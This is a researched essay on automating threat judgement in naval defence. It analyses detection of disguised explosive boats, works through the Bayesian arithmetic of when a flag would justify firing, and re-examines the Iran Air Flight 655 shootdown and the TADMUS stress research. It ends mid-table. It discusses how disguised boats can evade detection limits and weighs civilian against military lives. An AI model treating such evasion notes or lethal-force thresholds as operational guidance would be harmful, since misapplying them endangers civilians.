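A program can also be trained without hostile examples, by learning how ordinary vessels move and flagging those that move differently. *AIS Data-Driven Maritime Monitoring Based on Transformer* (2025) reviews programs built on the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. In four of the eight studies of vessel behaviour it covers, the program flags a ship as abnormal when some measurement passes a set limit. But an abnormal ship may not be hostile, since engine trouble can also make a ship move strangely. *AI in Maritime Security* (2025), another review, lists interpreting unusual vessel behaviour among the remaining problems.

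Many of these programs also depend on AIS, but people enter a ship's name and type into its transponder by hand, and some make mistakes or lie. One study in the first review describes an attempt to use gaps in the broadcasts by predicting when a ship's message should arrive. This may help with a tanker that stops transmitting in mid-ocean, but not with a motorboat that never transmitted, and most small boats lawfully don't transmit.

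*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of the approach. It deals with defending ports and anchored ships against uncrewed boats loaded with explosives, which Ukrainian forces have used in the Black Sea and Houthi forces in the Red Sea. Some of the Houthi boats looked like the fishing boats that work the same coast. A camera with good software may therefore label such a boat "fishing" or "recreational", which accurately describes its appearance.

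Reifschneider proposes comparing that label with a second source of evidence that disguise does not affect. The software takes the vessel's class from the camera and its motion from the radar, then checks whether vessels of that class normally move that way. A cargo ship that heads straight for a tanker berth is probably going to tie up there, but a motorboat doing the same at the same speed is more unusual, because recreational boaters seldom head straight for a tanker.

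The software compares a boat's speed and closing rate (how fast it is getting nearer to the protected site) with limits for its class. Each class with enough data has its own limits, and Reifschneider set each one so that about 5% of harmless approaches would exceed it. The software flags a boat that exceeds either limit. If it has too little data, or no limits for that class, it returns no result.

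#### The data

Reifschneider fitted models of normal movement to AIS tracks from the coasts of the United States, recorded from 1 to 7 June 2023. After cleaning, the data contained 95,849 tracks from 13,174 harmless vessels. The study used AIS positions in place of radar because no suitable radar data were available.

There were no public tracks of real attacks by uncrewed boats, so Reifschneider simulated some. Each simulation begins with the recorded track of a harmless boat that approached the site. At a chosen distance, the computer replaces the rest of the recording with a run at the target. This is a clever compromise because the traffic and the first part of each approach are real, and only the final run is invented.

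A separate experiment tested whether an attacker could fool the camera software with a printed patch on the hull. The patch hid the boat from the software in up to 29% of attempts, but in 420 attempts it never made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. A boat that the camera misses still shows up on radar, so a simple comparison of the two would reveal it. Physical disguise is therefore the harder problem, and the main results all assume that the disguise has already worked.

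#### Detection, false alarms and warning

The closing-rate comparison flagged 94–95% of boats that looked recreational and made a direct run at 15 to 20 knots (28 to 37 km/h) from within four nautical miles (7.4 km). The speed comparison alone flagged about 12%, because plenty of harmless motorboats go that fast. Closing rate works better because it reflects direction as well as speed. More elaborate statistical models did worse than these simple limits, and the best of them reached about 80%.

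False alarms were measured on harmless approaches that Reifschneider had kept out of the fitting. The two comparisons together flagged 37 of 757 approaches, or 4.9%. Among recreational boats they flagged 31 of 253, or 12.3%, which is the rate that would apply at a marina next to a naval base. All other vessels produced six false alarms in 504 approaches. The overall rate is low mainly because it includes ferries and cargo ships, which are easy to tell apart from a fast disguised boat.

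False alarms are even more common for harmless boats that come close to the site, which are the ones a nervous guard would be watching. Simulating the attacks required harmless tracks that came close to the site, and the closing-rate comparison flagged 31% of these tracks at some point.

The warning time depends on how far away the attack starts. When a boat began its run from six or twelve nautical miles away at 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate comparison gave 15 to 21 minutes of warning. When the run began within four miles, at the top speeds typical of each class, the median warning was 2.3 minutes, and from within one mile there was effectively none. Boats that move the way their apparent class normally does can escape both comparisons, but they take longer to arrive, which gives the defenders more time to notice other signs of a threat.

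Reifschneider acknowledges that these results do not estimate performance in the field. The simulated boats change speed instantly and then hold it, unlike real boats. Real radar loses contacts and mixes up nearby ones. The harmless traffic comes from one week in early summer and includes only boats that carry AIS, so it leaves out the small boats without AIS, which most resemble the threat. Owners entered the vessel types in the training data into their transponders themselves, so some of the "recreational" tracks may come from other kinds of vessel.

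Reifschneider recommends using the comparisons to decide which boats deserve attention first, not as "an autonomous interdiction method". A calculation from the study's figures strongly supports this recommendation.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that one in every 10,000 recreational boats approaching a port is an attacker. By Reifschneider's figures, the software flags 94% of attackers making direct runs at 20 knots and 12.3% of harmless recreational boats when either comparison can raise the flag.

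Among 10,000 approaching boats, one of them an attacker, software that flags 94% of attackers and 12.3% of harmless boats would flag about 1,230 harmless boats on average. The chance that a flagged boat is the attacker is therefore 0.94 divided by roughly 1,231, or about one in 1,300.

The assumed base rate is generous. A port with 100 recreational approaches a day would suffer between three and four attacks a year, which is far more than nearly any port in the world has to deal with. It would also get about 4,500 false flags a year, or twelve a day. With fewer attackers the flags would be worth even less, and with more attackers they would be worth a good deal more:

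| Attackers among approaching boats | Chance that a flagged boat is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 130 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 14 |
| 1 in 10 | nearly 1 in 2 |

The software is identical in every row.

The flag is still useful. A boat without a flag has about one chance in 146,000 of being an attacker, and a flagged boat is more than a hundred times as likely to be one. If a guard can look closely at only twelve out of a hundred boats a day, the twelve flagged boats are the best ones to check.

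If one boat in 10,000 is an attacker, the software would have to flag fewer than one harmless boat in 10,000, while still catching 94% of attackers, for half of its flags to be correct. That false-alarm rate is about 1,300 times lower than 12.3%. To be 95% confident that software had reached it, a tester would need to observe about 32,000 harmless approaches without a false alarm, and Reifschneider had 253.

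### When a flag would justify force

How sure should a defender be before shooting? The probability that the boat is hostile, given everything known about it, is *p*. The loss from attacking a harmless boat (a false engagement) is *F*, and the loss from leaving a hostile boat alone (a miss) is *M*, each compared with doing the right thing.

If the defender shoots, the boat is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If the defender holds fire, the boat is hostile with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *p* × *M*. Shooting has the lower expected loss only when

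(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*,

which rearranges to

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*.

The left side is the odds that the boat is hostile. The right side is how bad a false engagement is compared with a miss.

In the port example, the odds that a flagged boat is hostile are about 1 to 1,300. Shooting at a boat because of the flag alone would therefore make sense only if a miss were more than 1,300 times as bad as killing the people in a harmless boat. Suppose an attack would kill 30 sailors, a mistaken shot would kill three people on a day trip, and every life counts the same. Then *F*/*M* is 0.1, and shooting makes sense only if the probability that the boat is hostile is above one in eleven (about 9%), which is more than a hundred times the probability for a flagged boat.

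People disagree about whether every life should count the same. Some would say that sailors have accepted a risk that day trippers have not, and others that a navy's first duty is to its own crews. Many would add that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. If a defender counts each civilian as ten sailors, *F*/*M* rises to 1 and the required probability to 50%. If civilians get no weight, *F*/*M* is zero, and following the rule means shooting at every boat that has any chance of being hostile.

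Records of past attacks may show how many people a boat full of explosives tends to kill, and tests may show how often a shot stops such a boat. If shooting often fails, *M* should be smaller, because less of the loss is avoidable. But how much a stranger's life should weigh against a sailor's is a value judgement that data can't settle, and somebody has to make it before the machine runs if the machine is to act alone.

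People can decide how bad a false engagement is compared with a miss without realizing they have done so. If a hostility score really is a probability, every threshold implies a ratio between the two harms. A threshold of 0.9 implies that a false engagement is nine times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 0.5 implies that they are equally bad, and a programmer who keeps 0.5 because it was the default has made that judgment. Auslander and colleagues tuned their programs to a standard score that balances the share of attacks caught against the share of attack labels that are correct. This is a reasonable way to compare programs, but nobody chose that balance by considering the fishermen who could be killed by mistake. Reifschneider's target of 5% is sensible for alerts but would be morally unacceptable as a rule for opening fire.

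Supporters of automation can reasonably answer that a frightened lieutenant also weighs possible losses by some ratio, and nobody knows what it is. It would arguably be better for a government to choose the ratio calmly, write it down and have every ship apply it. But the people who set it in advance can't know that a children's sailing race will pass the base on Saturday, or that the ship behind the target carries ammunition. Either fact changes the losses, and software that uses only a boat's class and motion would not take it into account.

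The rule also sets only a minimum requirement, that shooting has a lower expected loss than doing nothing. A defender would still have to meet conditions for self-defence such as those in the Sanremo handbook.

### Raising the odds before using force

Defenders of such systems can fairly object that nobody sensible would shoot because of one flag. After a flag, the ship would query the boat by radio, then warn it, then send somebody to inspect it, and each step would add evidence. Only a boat that failed at every stage would be in any danger.

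The same inequality supports this, because it applies to any response once *F* and *M* are replaced by the losses for that response. A needless radio call irritates a boater for a minute, which is surely less than a ten-thousandth of the loss a defender might avoid by discovering an attack early. Odds of 1 to 1,300 are therefore more than enough to justify a radio call, though far too low to justify firing a missile.

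Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a boat is hostile by the rate at which attackers produce it, divided by the rate at which harmless boats do. In the table below, the figures for the flag come from Reifschneider, and the rest are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Evidence | Attackers | Harmless boats | Odds that the boat is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 9,999 |
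| The software flags it | 94% | 12.3% | 1 to 1,308 |
| It gives no good answer by radio | 95% | 20% | 1 to 275 |
| It keeps coming after a clear warning | 90% | 2% | 1 to 6 |
| A patrol crew sees signs of an attack | 80% | 0.5% | 26 to 1 |

After the last step, the probability that the boat is hostile is about 96%. How high it must be before a defender may shoot is again a value judgement. A defender who requires 9% could shoot after the boat ignores the warning, when the probability is about 14%, but one who requires 50% would have to wait for the patrol crew. Most of the improvement comes from the last two steps, in which people make the boat react or go and look at it. The software selects which boats go through these steps.

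In practice the odds would rise more slowly than in the table. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others once we know whether the boat is hostile, and often it isn't. A skipper with a broken radio can neither answer the query nor hear the warning, so one fault makes the boat fail two tests. An attacker who disguised a boat may also have prepared a plausible answer. Similarly, a second camera that sees the same disguise adds almost no new evidence, while radar adds a lot because it measures something else.

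The inspection also helps only if the inspectors form their own judgment. If they take the flag as proof and see what they expect to see, the last row of the table loses most of its value.

A defender's options also depend on how much time there is. Fifteen or twenty minutes are enough for a radio call, a warning and perhaps a patrol boat, while two minutes may be enough only for the call. Britain's defence laboratory has tested a remotely operated long-range loudspeaker and a device for stopping suspect craft. A defender could use these after a radio call and before opening fire, but they also take time. An attack that begins close to its target leaves time for very few of these steps, and advocates of full automation usually have this case in mind.

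A machine can decide within those two minutes, which a committee cannot do, but its speed does not make the boat any more likely to be hostile. If the evidence at that moment puts the odds of hostility at 1 to 1,300, a machine that shoots at once will be wrong about as often as a person who does the same.

A port can keep most harmless boats away from a warship by closing the water around it to pleasure boats, marking the boundary clearly and sending a patrol to turn back people who stray across it. This makes the base rate of hostile boats inside the boundary much higher, perhaps the one in 100 or one in 10 of the earlier table, without any improvement in the software. The crew can also make its radio calls and give its warnings at the boundary, while there is still time for an answer. Reifschneider makes the related recommendation that a port set its limits to suit the responses it has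 available. A warship passing through a busy strait has fewer such options because it can't close the strait.

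## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles, had measured the airliner's height and speed correctly throughout. People cite this case more often than any other against human judgement, but the correct measurements alone do not show that the crew should have left the judgement to the machine.

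Most of the evidence comes from an investigation that Rear Admiral William Fogarty led in the weeks after the shooting. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Fogarty's report along with comments by General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crist and Crowe accepted most of the report but disagreed about how much the crew's worst mistake mattered.

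### USS Stark and the cost of waiting

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had known about the jet for an hour. Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 missions in nine months looking for ships that traded with Iran, and had never attacked an American warship. According to a 1988 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*, a radar operator asked permission to warn the pilot about six minutes before the first missile hit. The officer in charge answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, and the officer took another two minutes to notice. According to the official timeline, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1987), the crew also thought the jet's radar was only searching.

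Automatic equipment did little to help. A sailor had switched off the audible missile warning because, he later said, it was triggered too easily. The Phalanx, a gun that can shoot down missiles by itself, was on standby. In automatic mode, it might have stopped the missiles, although they may have come in along the edge of its blind zone.

The Stark's rules of engagement already allowed it to defend itself, but it never fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy had reprimanded the captain and the weapons officer and that their careers were over. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules, which Crowe summarized as stressing that a ship did not have to be shot at before responding and that captains had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their people. Fogarty lists the attack on the Stark among the reasons for the decision to fire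 on Flight 655.

### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, which was both a civil airport and a military airfield. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. The flight to Dubai was scheduled to leave at 9:50 but left at 10:17, four minutes after the Vincennes had opened fire on the gunboats. Times in the table are Iranian, and the distances (in nautical miles) and altitudes are those Aegis recorded.

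| Time | Distance | Height | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | The Vincennes sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
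| 10:22 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Operators report that the aircraft is descending, and Rogers decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship and hit the airliner at 8 miles |

About seven minutes passed between detection and firing. Rogers first heard of a possible air threat 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and for most of that time he was directing the fight against the boats. One of the ship's two big guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and equipment onto the control room floor.

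The radio warnings did little to resolve the doubt. Some went out on a military frequency, and the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the civil distress frequency. Even if he heard the warnings, he might not have known they were meant for him. According to a 1993 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, the Navy later acknowledged that only one warning was unmistakable. The frigate USS Sides sent it 40 seconds before the launch.

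Rogers had also helped create the time pressure. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, Rogers pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders after one of them had fired near his ship's helicopter. Data from Aegis later showed that the boats turned towards the Vincennes only after Rogers had received permission to shoot at them. No program for classifying aircraft would have kept the ship out of that fight.

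### What the crew reported and what Aegis recorded

The ship's computers saved their data on tape, so investigators could compare the crew's reports with what the sensors had measured.

| | What people on the Vincennes reported | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode II, code 1100, which Iranian F-14s used | Mode III, code 6760, throughout |
| Height near the time of firing | 7,800 feet and descending | Over 12,000 feet and climbing |
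| Speed near the time of firing | 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Route | Off the usual line and veering towards an American ship | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from the centre |

Aircraft answer identification friend or foe (IFF) queries in several modes. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Airbus had never delivered a plane that could transmit in Mode II, and Aegis recorded no Mode II reply from Flight 655. The false Mode II code appeared on a separate panel that the sailor in charge of identification could use to send his own queries.

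That panel accepted replies only from within a limited area, called a range gate, which the operator set. The sailor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, which placed the gate over the airport, and kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved across his screen, but the gate stayed over the airport because it had to be moved by hand. A military aircraft parked there could therefore answer the query, and the panel would show its code while the sailor was looking at the airliner. Atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying radio signals much further than normal. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had sent the code, but Crist found this explanation plausible.

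The altitude error is harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitude reports until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept track of the air picture, began to report that it was descending. He may have been reading out the distance, which was falling, and his listeners took the numbers for altitude. Or he may have confused the two figures on his own display.

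Some of the crew's memories may also date from after the shooting. The air control supervisor remembered the plane at 7,800 feet and six miles away. Aegis recorded that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the wreck fell into the sea. The ship did not record conversations inside the control room, so nobody can check exactly what Rogers heard before he fired.

### Scenario fulfillment

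Fogarty was puzzled that the tapes and the testimony differed, so he asked Navy medical specialists in combat stress for help. Using their advice, he concluded that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". Task fixation means becoming so absorbed in one task that one stops noticing other things.

The specialists also suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone with a story already in mind unconsciously changes the evidence to fit it. After the report of the military code, the coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking. One might expect an attacking F-14 that ignored warnings to dive and speed up, and he reported that it did, although his console showed a steady climb. More data does not necessarily correct such a mistake, because the person reads it as further confirmation. The officers whom Liebhaber and Feher studied also started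 with a guess and fitted awkward facts into it, but the coordinator apparently got the facts themselves wrong.

Several people could then have caught the error but did not. The coordinator thought the officer above him was inexperienced and weak, so he took the lead. He used every gap on the internal radio circuit to repeat his reports, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on as fact. He could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the console in front of him, but he told investigators he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers did not normally read such a console because he thought his operators were better at it.

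Stress is a less certain cause than later accounts suggest. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, quotes a draft by the same medical team, which Rogers had published in his memoir. The team called it "highly implausible" that five or more people, many of them experienced, had all misread their displays in the same way. Fogarty had written only that stress "may" have played a major role, but Roberts points out that this speculation came to be treated as a finding. Within months, five psychologists who had read Fogarty's report told Congress that stress clearly had contributed, and Congress paid for a research programme on decisions under stress.

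The medical team's objection would be stronger if the five had reached their conclusions separately, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had. If one of them was shouting that the aircraft was diving, the others may have remembered his words as something they had seen.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether the false report of a descent had been decisive in Rogers's decision to fire. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack the ship and Rogers had other reasons to be afraid. Fogarty found that no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy had caused the shooting. Crist nevertheless sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Rogers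 received the Legion of Merit medal at the end of his tour. A captain who compared Rogers's treatment with that of the Stark's captain could reasonably conclude that waiting too long to fire was more dangerous than firing by mistake, both to his ship and to his career.

### One number for two aircraft

Rogers had another explanation for the descent. Dotterway (1992) examined this explanation in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, and found support for it in Fogarty's own figures.

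American ships in the area shared their tracks over a data link, and each track had a four-digit number. The Vincennes assigned the airliner 4474, and the Sides assigned it 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 and freed 4474 for reuse without alerting anyone. Another ship then happened to assign 4474 to an American attack plane descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, somebody typed in the number and read out the attack plane's figures instead of the airliner's.

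The tapes show that at 10:22 someone at a fire-control console called up track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was 110 miles away in a different direction, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The Vincennes crew reported 445 knots for their supposed F-14, but the airliner never exceeded about 385.

But Fogarty's report states that no mix-up of track numbers occurred on the data link. Five seconds of data about a plane at 11,900 feet also do not easily explain repeated reports of a descent or a height of 7,800 feet. Rogers had an obvious interest in an explanation that blamed the computer, and Dotterway relied partly on interviews with him. Cox now presents the mix-up as fact, while Roberts thought nobody might ever know for certain what caused the confusion.

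If Rogers and Dotterway are right, the case for automation becomes somewhat stronger. Aegis gave the airliner a number that the crew could see and a hidden internal number that never changed. The crew had to use the visible number, which could change without their knowledge, whereas a program using the internal number would have kept track of the right aircraft. A simple alert when the visible number changed might also have solved the problem.

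### Would the system have judged better alone?

Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data from his combat system, he "might not have engaged". This is the investigation's best support for removing people from the judgement, but Fogarty was imagining a captain who read accurate figures and then decided for himself. His remark is therefore an argument for showing captains the data directly instead of relaying it through a chain of excited people.

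Aegis did not judge whether aircraft were hostile, so it had not judged the airliner harmless. Crowe wrote that it was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. To replace the crew's judgement, the Navy would have needed another program to turn the measurements into a hostility score, and the correct measurements gave conflicting evidence.

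The civil code, the steady climb and the airway suggested an airliner. But the aircraft was 27 minutes late, had left an airfield with F-14s on it, was heading straight for a ship in a battle and did not answer the radio. The signs of an airliner were also weaker evidence than they look now, because Iranian military aircraft had sometimes used civil codes and flown along civil airways. Crowe concluded that even if nobody had reported an F-14, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

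If Crowe is right, accurate data alone would not have saved Flight 655. A sailor labelled it an assumed enemy as it crossed the coast, before anyone had reported a false code or a descent. The sailor was apparently following a standing instruction, which a computer could have applied more quickly and to every aircraft.

The death tolls from the two disasters give a rough idea of how sure a captain should be before firing. Suppose that firing on a harmless contact kills 290 people, as on Flight 655, that failing to stop an attacker kills 37, as on the Stark, and that every life counts the same. By the inequality in the previous section, a captain should then fire only if the probability that the contact is hostile is above 290/(290 + 37), or about 89%. The threshold would be lower if an attack might sink the ship, or if most harmless contacts carried fewer people than an airliner. But a rule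 that treats an unknown aircraft as an enemy until somebody proves otherwise requires far less certainty than this.

A program that learned from the Navy's experience might also have been biased. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to commercial flights. Yet about 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the region in one week that July. A program trained on the challenges would have greatly underestimated how common airliners were, and so might a crew that remembered mainly the aircraft it had worried about.

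Software could certainly have done some of the crew's tasks better. After the aircraft appeared, a sailor looked for it in the airline timetable but missed the listing. Cox blames the dark control room, the late departure and a difference in time zones. Shuger writes in *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?* that the timetable was not in the ship's computers, and the sailor had to search hundreds of printed pages. A computer could have converted the time zones and reported at once that an overdue flight to Dubai matched the aircraft's route. Rogers could then have decided how much weight to give that match.

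The main thing missing was a reliable way to identify the aircraft, not speed. Fogarty observed that naval weapons could hit a contact at longer range, and often sooner, than sensors could identify it. He considered a visual check the only sure way to tell an airliner from an attacker, and no American fighter was available to make one. He proposed telling Iran that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". Crist rejected the proposal because diplomats were already handling the matter through the UN's civil aviation body, but his comments do not dispute the claim about navies.

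### The people who judged correctly

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had much simpler equipment, but its crew saw nearly the same picture through the data link. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, decided that the aircraft was no threat. He told *Proceedings* in the 1993 article that it was climbing and slow, gave off no military radar signals and was well within range of his missiles. He also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. Some of his sailors recognised the aircraft's transponder code as that of a commercial flight.

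The comparison is not entirely fair to Rogers. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner would pass it at a distance, not almost overhead. Carlson also criticised Rogers severely. In 1989 he wrote that other officers called the cruiser "Robo Cruiser" because of its aggressive behaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. But Fogarty's report, written long before the interview, also records that Carlson had judged the aircraft harmless and that people in his control room had shouted about a commercial flight. So people could judge the aircraft correctly from the available data, at least when they were not under fire.

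The Sides never passed its correct assessment of the aircraft to Rogers. Carlson was astonished to hear that the Vincennes meant to fire, but reminded himself that the cruiser had Aegis and an intelligence team on board. "He must know something I don't know," he recalled thinking. The reputation of Aegis kept him from correcting a human error, and he later took some of the blame for not speaking up.

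One officer on the Vincennes saw the aircraft slowly rising, stood up and told Rogers that it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. The warning conflicted with a military code, an F-14 label that everyone could see on the large screen, and the repeated claims of a sailor who insisted that an attack was coming.

### Decisions made before the ship sailed

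The four large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers showed each contact's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. Somebody had to read the altitude from a smaller display and, in the middle of a battle, compare it with an earlier number from memory to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended that the Navy examine ways of showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

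Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis at RCA, the company that built it, had asked for something similar in the mid-1970s, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). He had used earlier systems of this kind in the Vietnam War and wanted the display to show how fast a contact's altitude was changing. He recalls arguing with his boss until he was screaming, but the display went to sea without the feature.

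Ding argues that this was typical of how the military bought software. Under the "waterfall" method, a contractor writes down all the requirements, then designs the system, builds it and tests it, rarely returning to an earlier step. Its users try it near the end, when changing the basic design has become too expensive. Jaffe remembers that the Navy discussed one requirements document only once, in a meeting of a few hours. Ding therefore thinks that accounts starting with the crew's behaviour in the last few minutes start too late. Ding makes a similar case about the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

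Jaffe's account relies on his memory of an old dispute, but Ding also cites evidence that doesn't depend on hindsight. Three weeks after the shooting, the General Accounting Office, which investigates spending for Congress, published a critical report on how the Navy had tested Aegis. Its staff had finished their interviews in March, before the shooting. They found that crews in the tests could roughly predict the timing, direction and type of threats. Such tests cannot show how well a crew will recognise an airliner that takes off unexpectedly during a gunfight.

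Ding's argument explains some of the errors better than others. An upward arrow might well have stopped the reports of a descent, and a range gate that followed the selected aircraft would probably have prevented the false military code. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into such a gate. Neither change would have altered the instruction to treat unknown aircraft as enemies or the decision to chase gunboats into Iranian waters. If Crowe was right about the descent, Rogers might have given the same order even if better displays had given him accurate information.

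Full automation would make the early decisions matter even more, because no officer could dispute the program's label, as an officer on the Vincennes could. Someone would have to decide in advance what the program should assume about an aircraft it cannot identify, how far it should trust a transponder code, and what it should conclude when an aircraft does not answer radio calls.

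## What research shows about judging threats under stress

The Vincennes case can't show whether the same crew would have judged better in calmer conditions. Congress then funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which the US Navy ran for much of the 1990s. Its researchers put experienced officers in a simulated control room, recorded their mistakes and tried to reduce them with better displays and training. The officers made many mistakes, but very few involved firing at the wrong aircraft.

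### How stress might distort a judgement

One proposed mechanism is overloaded memory. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) describe an officer who has to remember that contact 7022 was at 14,000 feet a minute ago. The officer must subtract its present altitude of 10,000 feet to tell that it is diving, while two or three other contacts need attention. Stress reduces how much people can hold in mind and narrows their attention to fewer signs.

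Hutchins and colleagues distinguish these mental limits from limits in the data. As a rule of thumb, they write, an aircraft above 20,000 feet is not considered a threat, while one below 10,000 feet is considered more threatening. Many aircraft fly between those altitudes, as Flight 655 did when the Vincennes fired. A computer would not forget an altitude, which would remove the first kind of limit, but it would still have to interpret an altitude that fits both an airliner and an attacker.

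Experienced officers routinely consider few options and commit early to one explanation, two other habits that have been attributed to stress. Hutchins and colleagues report an analysis of 183 decisions from 14 real incidents in the control rooms of Aegis cruisers. The officers reached about 87% of their assessments by recognising a familiar pattern, and they compared several courses of action in only 5% of cases. This is usually a fast and sensible way to work, but it goes wrong when something new looks like something familiar.

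Participants in Liebhaber and Feher's studies also stuck to their first guess, and they offered an explanation for a conflicting fact only about 36% of the time. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that some officers in the TADMUS simulator kept their first assessment through a whole scenario regardless of new information. Officers also confused track 7003 with track 7033 and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. They were not under fire, yet their errors closely resemble those that investigators and Rogers proposed to explain the Vincennes incident.

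### Mostly errors of omission

The first TADMUS experiment tested six pairs, each made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts that mattered and many more in the background. Raters counted an error as serious if it could cause deaths or significant political embarrassment. The pairs averaged 14 serious errors, apparently per scenario, with a range of 9 to 22.

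Most of these errors were failures to act. The officers took only about half of the actions their rules of engagement required. They forgot to warn an aircraft, forgot that they had already warned it, or did nothing when it came close enough to fire at them. Hutchins and colleagues list only two wrong engagements, both of Mirage fighters. These counted as errors because the officers had skipped a step, such as identifying the aircraft or warning it first, so the aircraft were not necessarily harmless.

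So these officers behaved more like the crew of the Stark than the crew of the Vincennes. A computer that reminded them of the next step would have helped a lot, without having to judge anyone's intentions.

The experiment also can't show how much stress contributed to the errors. Hutchins and colleagues don't report how the same officers performed in an easy scenario, so the errors might equally be due to poor displays, too many contacts or unfamiliar equipment. Although the scenarios were hectic, the officers were in a laboratory and faced no danger.

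### What displays and training changed

The researchers then built a display so that officers would have less to remember, but deliberately left the decisions to them. It plotted an aircraft's altitude and distance over time, showed whether the aircraft was within range to fire, and listed the actions due at each point. Another panel showed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it. A later version added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Jaffe had wanted for Aegis in the 1970s.

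Morrison and colleagues tested the display on eight expert teams, each of which did two scenarios with it and two without. With the display, the teams named more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but there was no clear difference by the end. They also took more of the required defensive actions in time, and issued about as many warnings as they did without it. Morrison and colleagues suggest that officers with a clearer picture may have felt able to hold off on provocative steps. This is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact. They did not report how often teams labelled harmless aircraft hostile, so the experiment does not show whether the display would prevent another shootdown like that of Flight 655.

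*Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making* (1998) describes a training course built around an imaginary, infallible crystal ball. When an officer thinks an aircraft is hostile, the instructor says the crystal ball shows it isn't, and the officer has to explain how all the evidence could still be true. The instructor then says the crystal ball rules out that explanation, and the officer has to find another. The exercise is meant to expose the assumptions behind an assessment before anyone acts on it.

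In a real incident, an air-defence officer on an Aegis cruiser judged an aircraft's intent by testing explanations for its behaviour. The aircraft was approaching low from the direction of Iran and did not answer IFF queries, but it was oddly slow for an attacker. A slow attacker might be searching for the ship by eye or by radar, but this aircraft was flying in a straight line and sending out no signals. The pilot might already know where the ship was, but the aircraft wasn't heading directly for it. The only explanation left was that the pilot meant to shoot blind, which seemed far-fetched, so the officer held fire and warned the aircraft with fire-control radar. The pilot then switched on the transponder and sent a friendly code.

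The researchers tested the course on two groups of officers. In the first, 40 received 90 minutes of training and 20 heard a lecture on problem solving. In the second, 35 took tests before and after about four hours of training. There was no control group for the second, so practice with the tests may explain some of the improvement.

| | First group: untrained and trained | Second group: before and after |
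|---|---|---|
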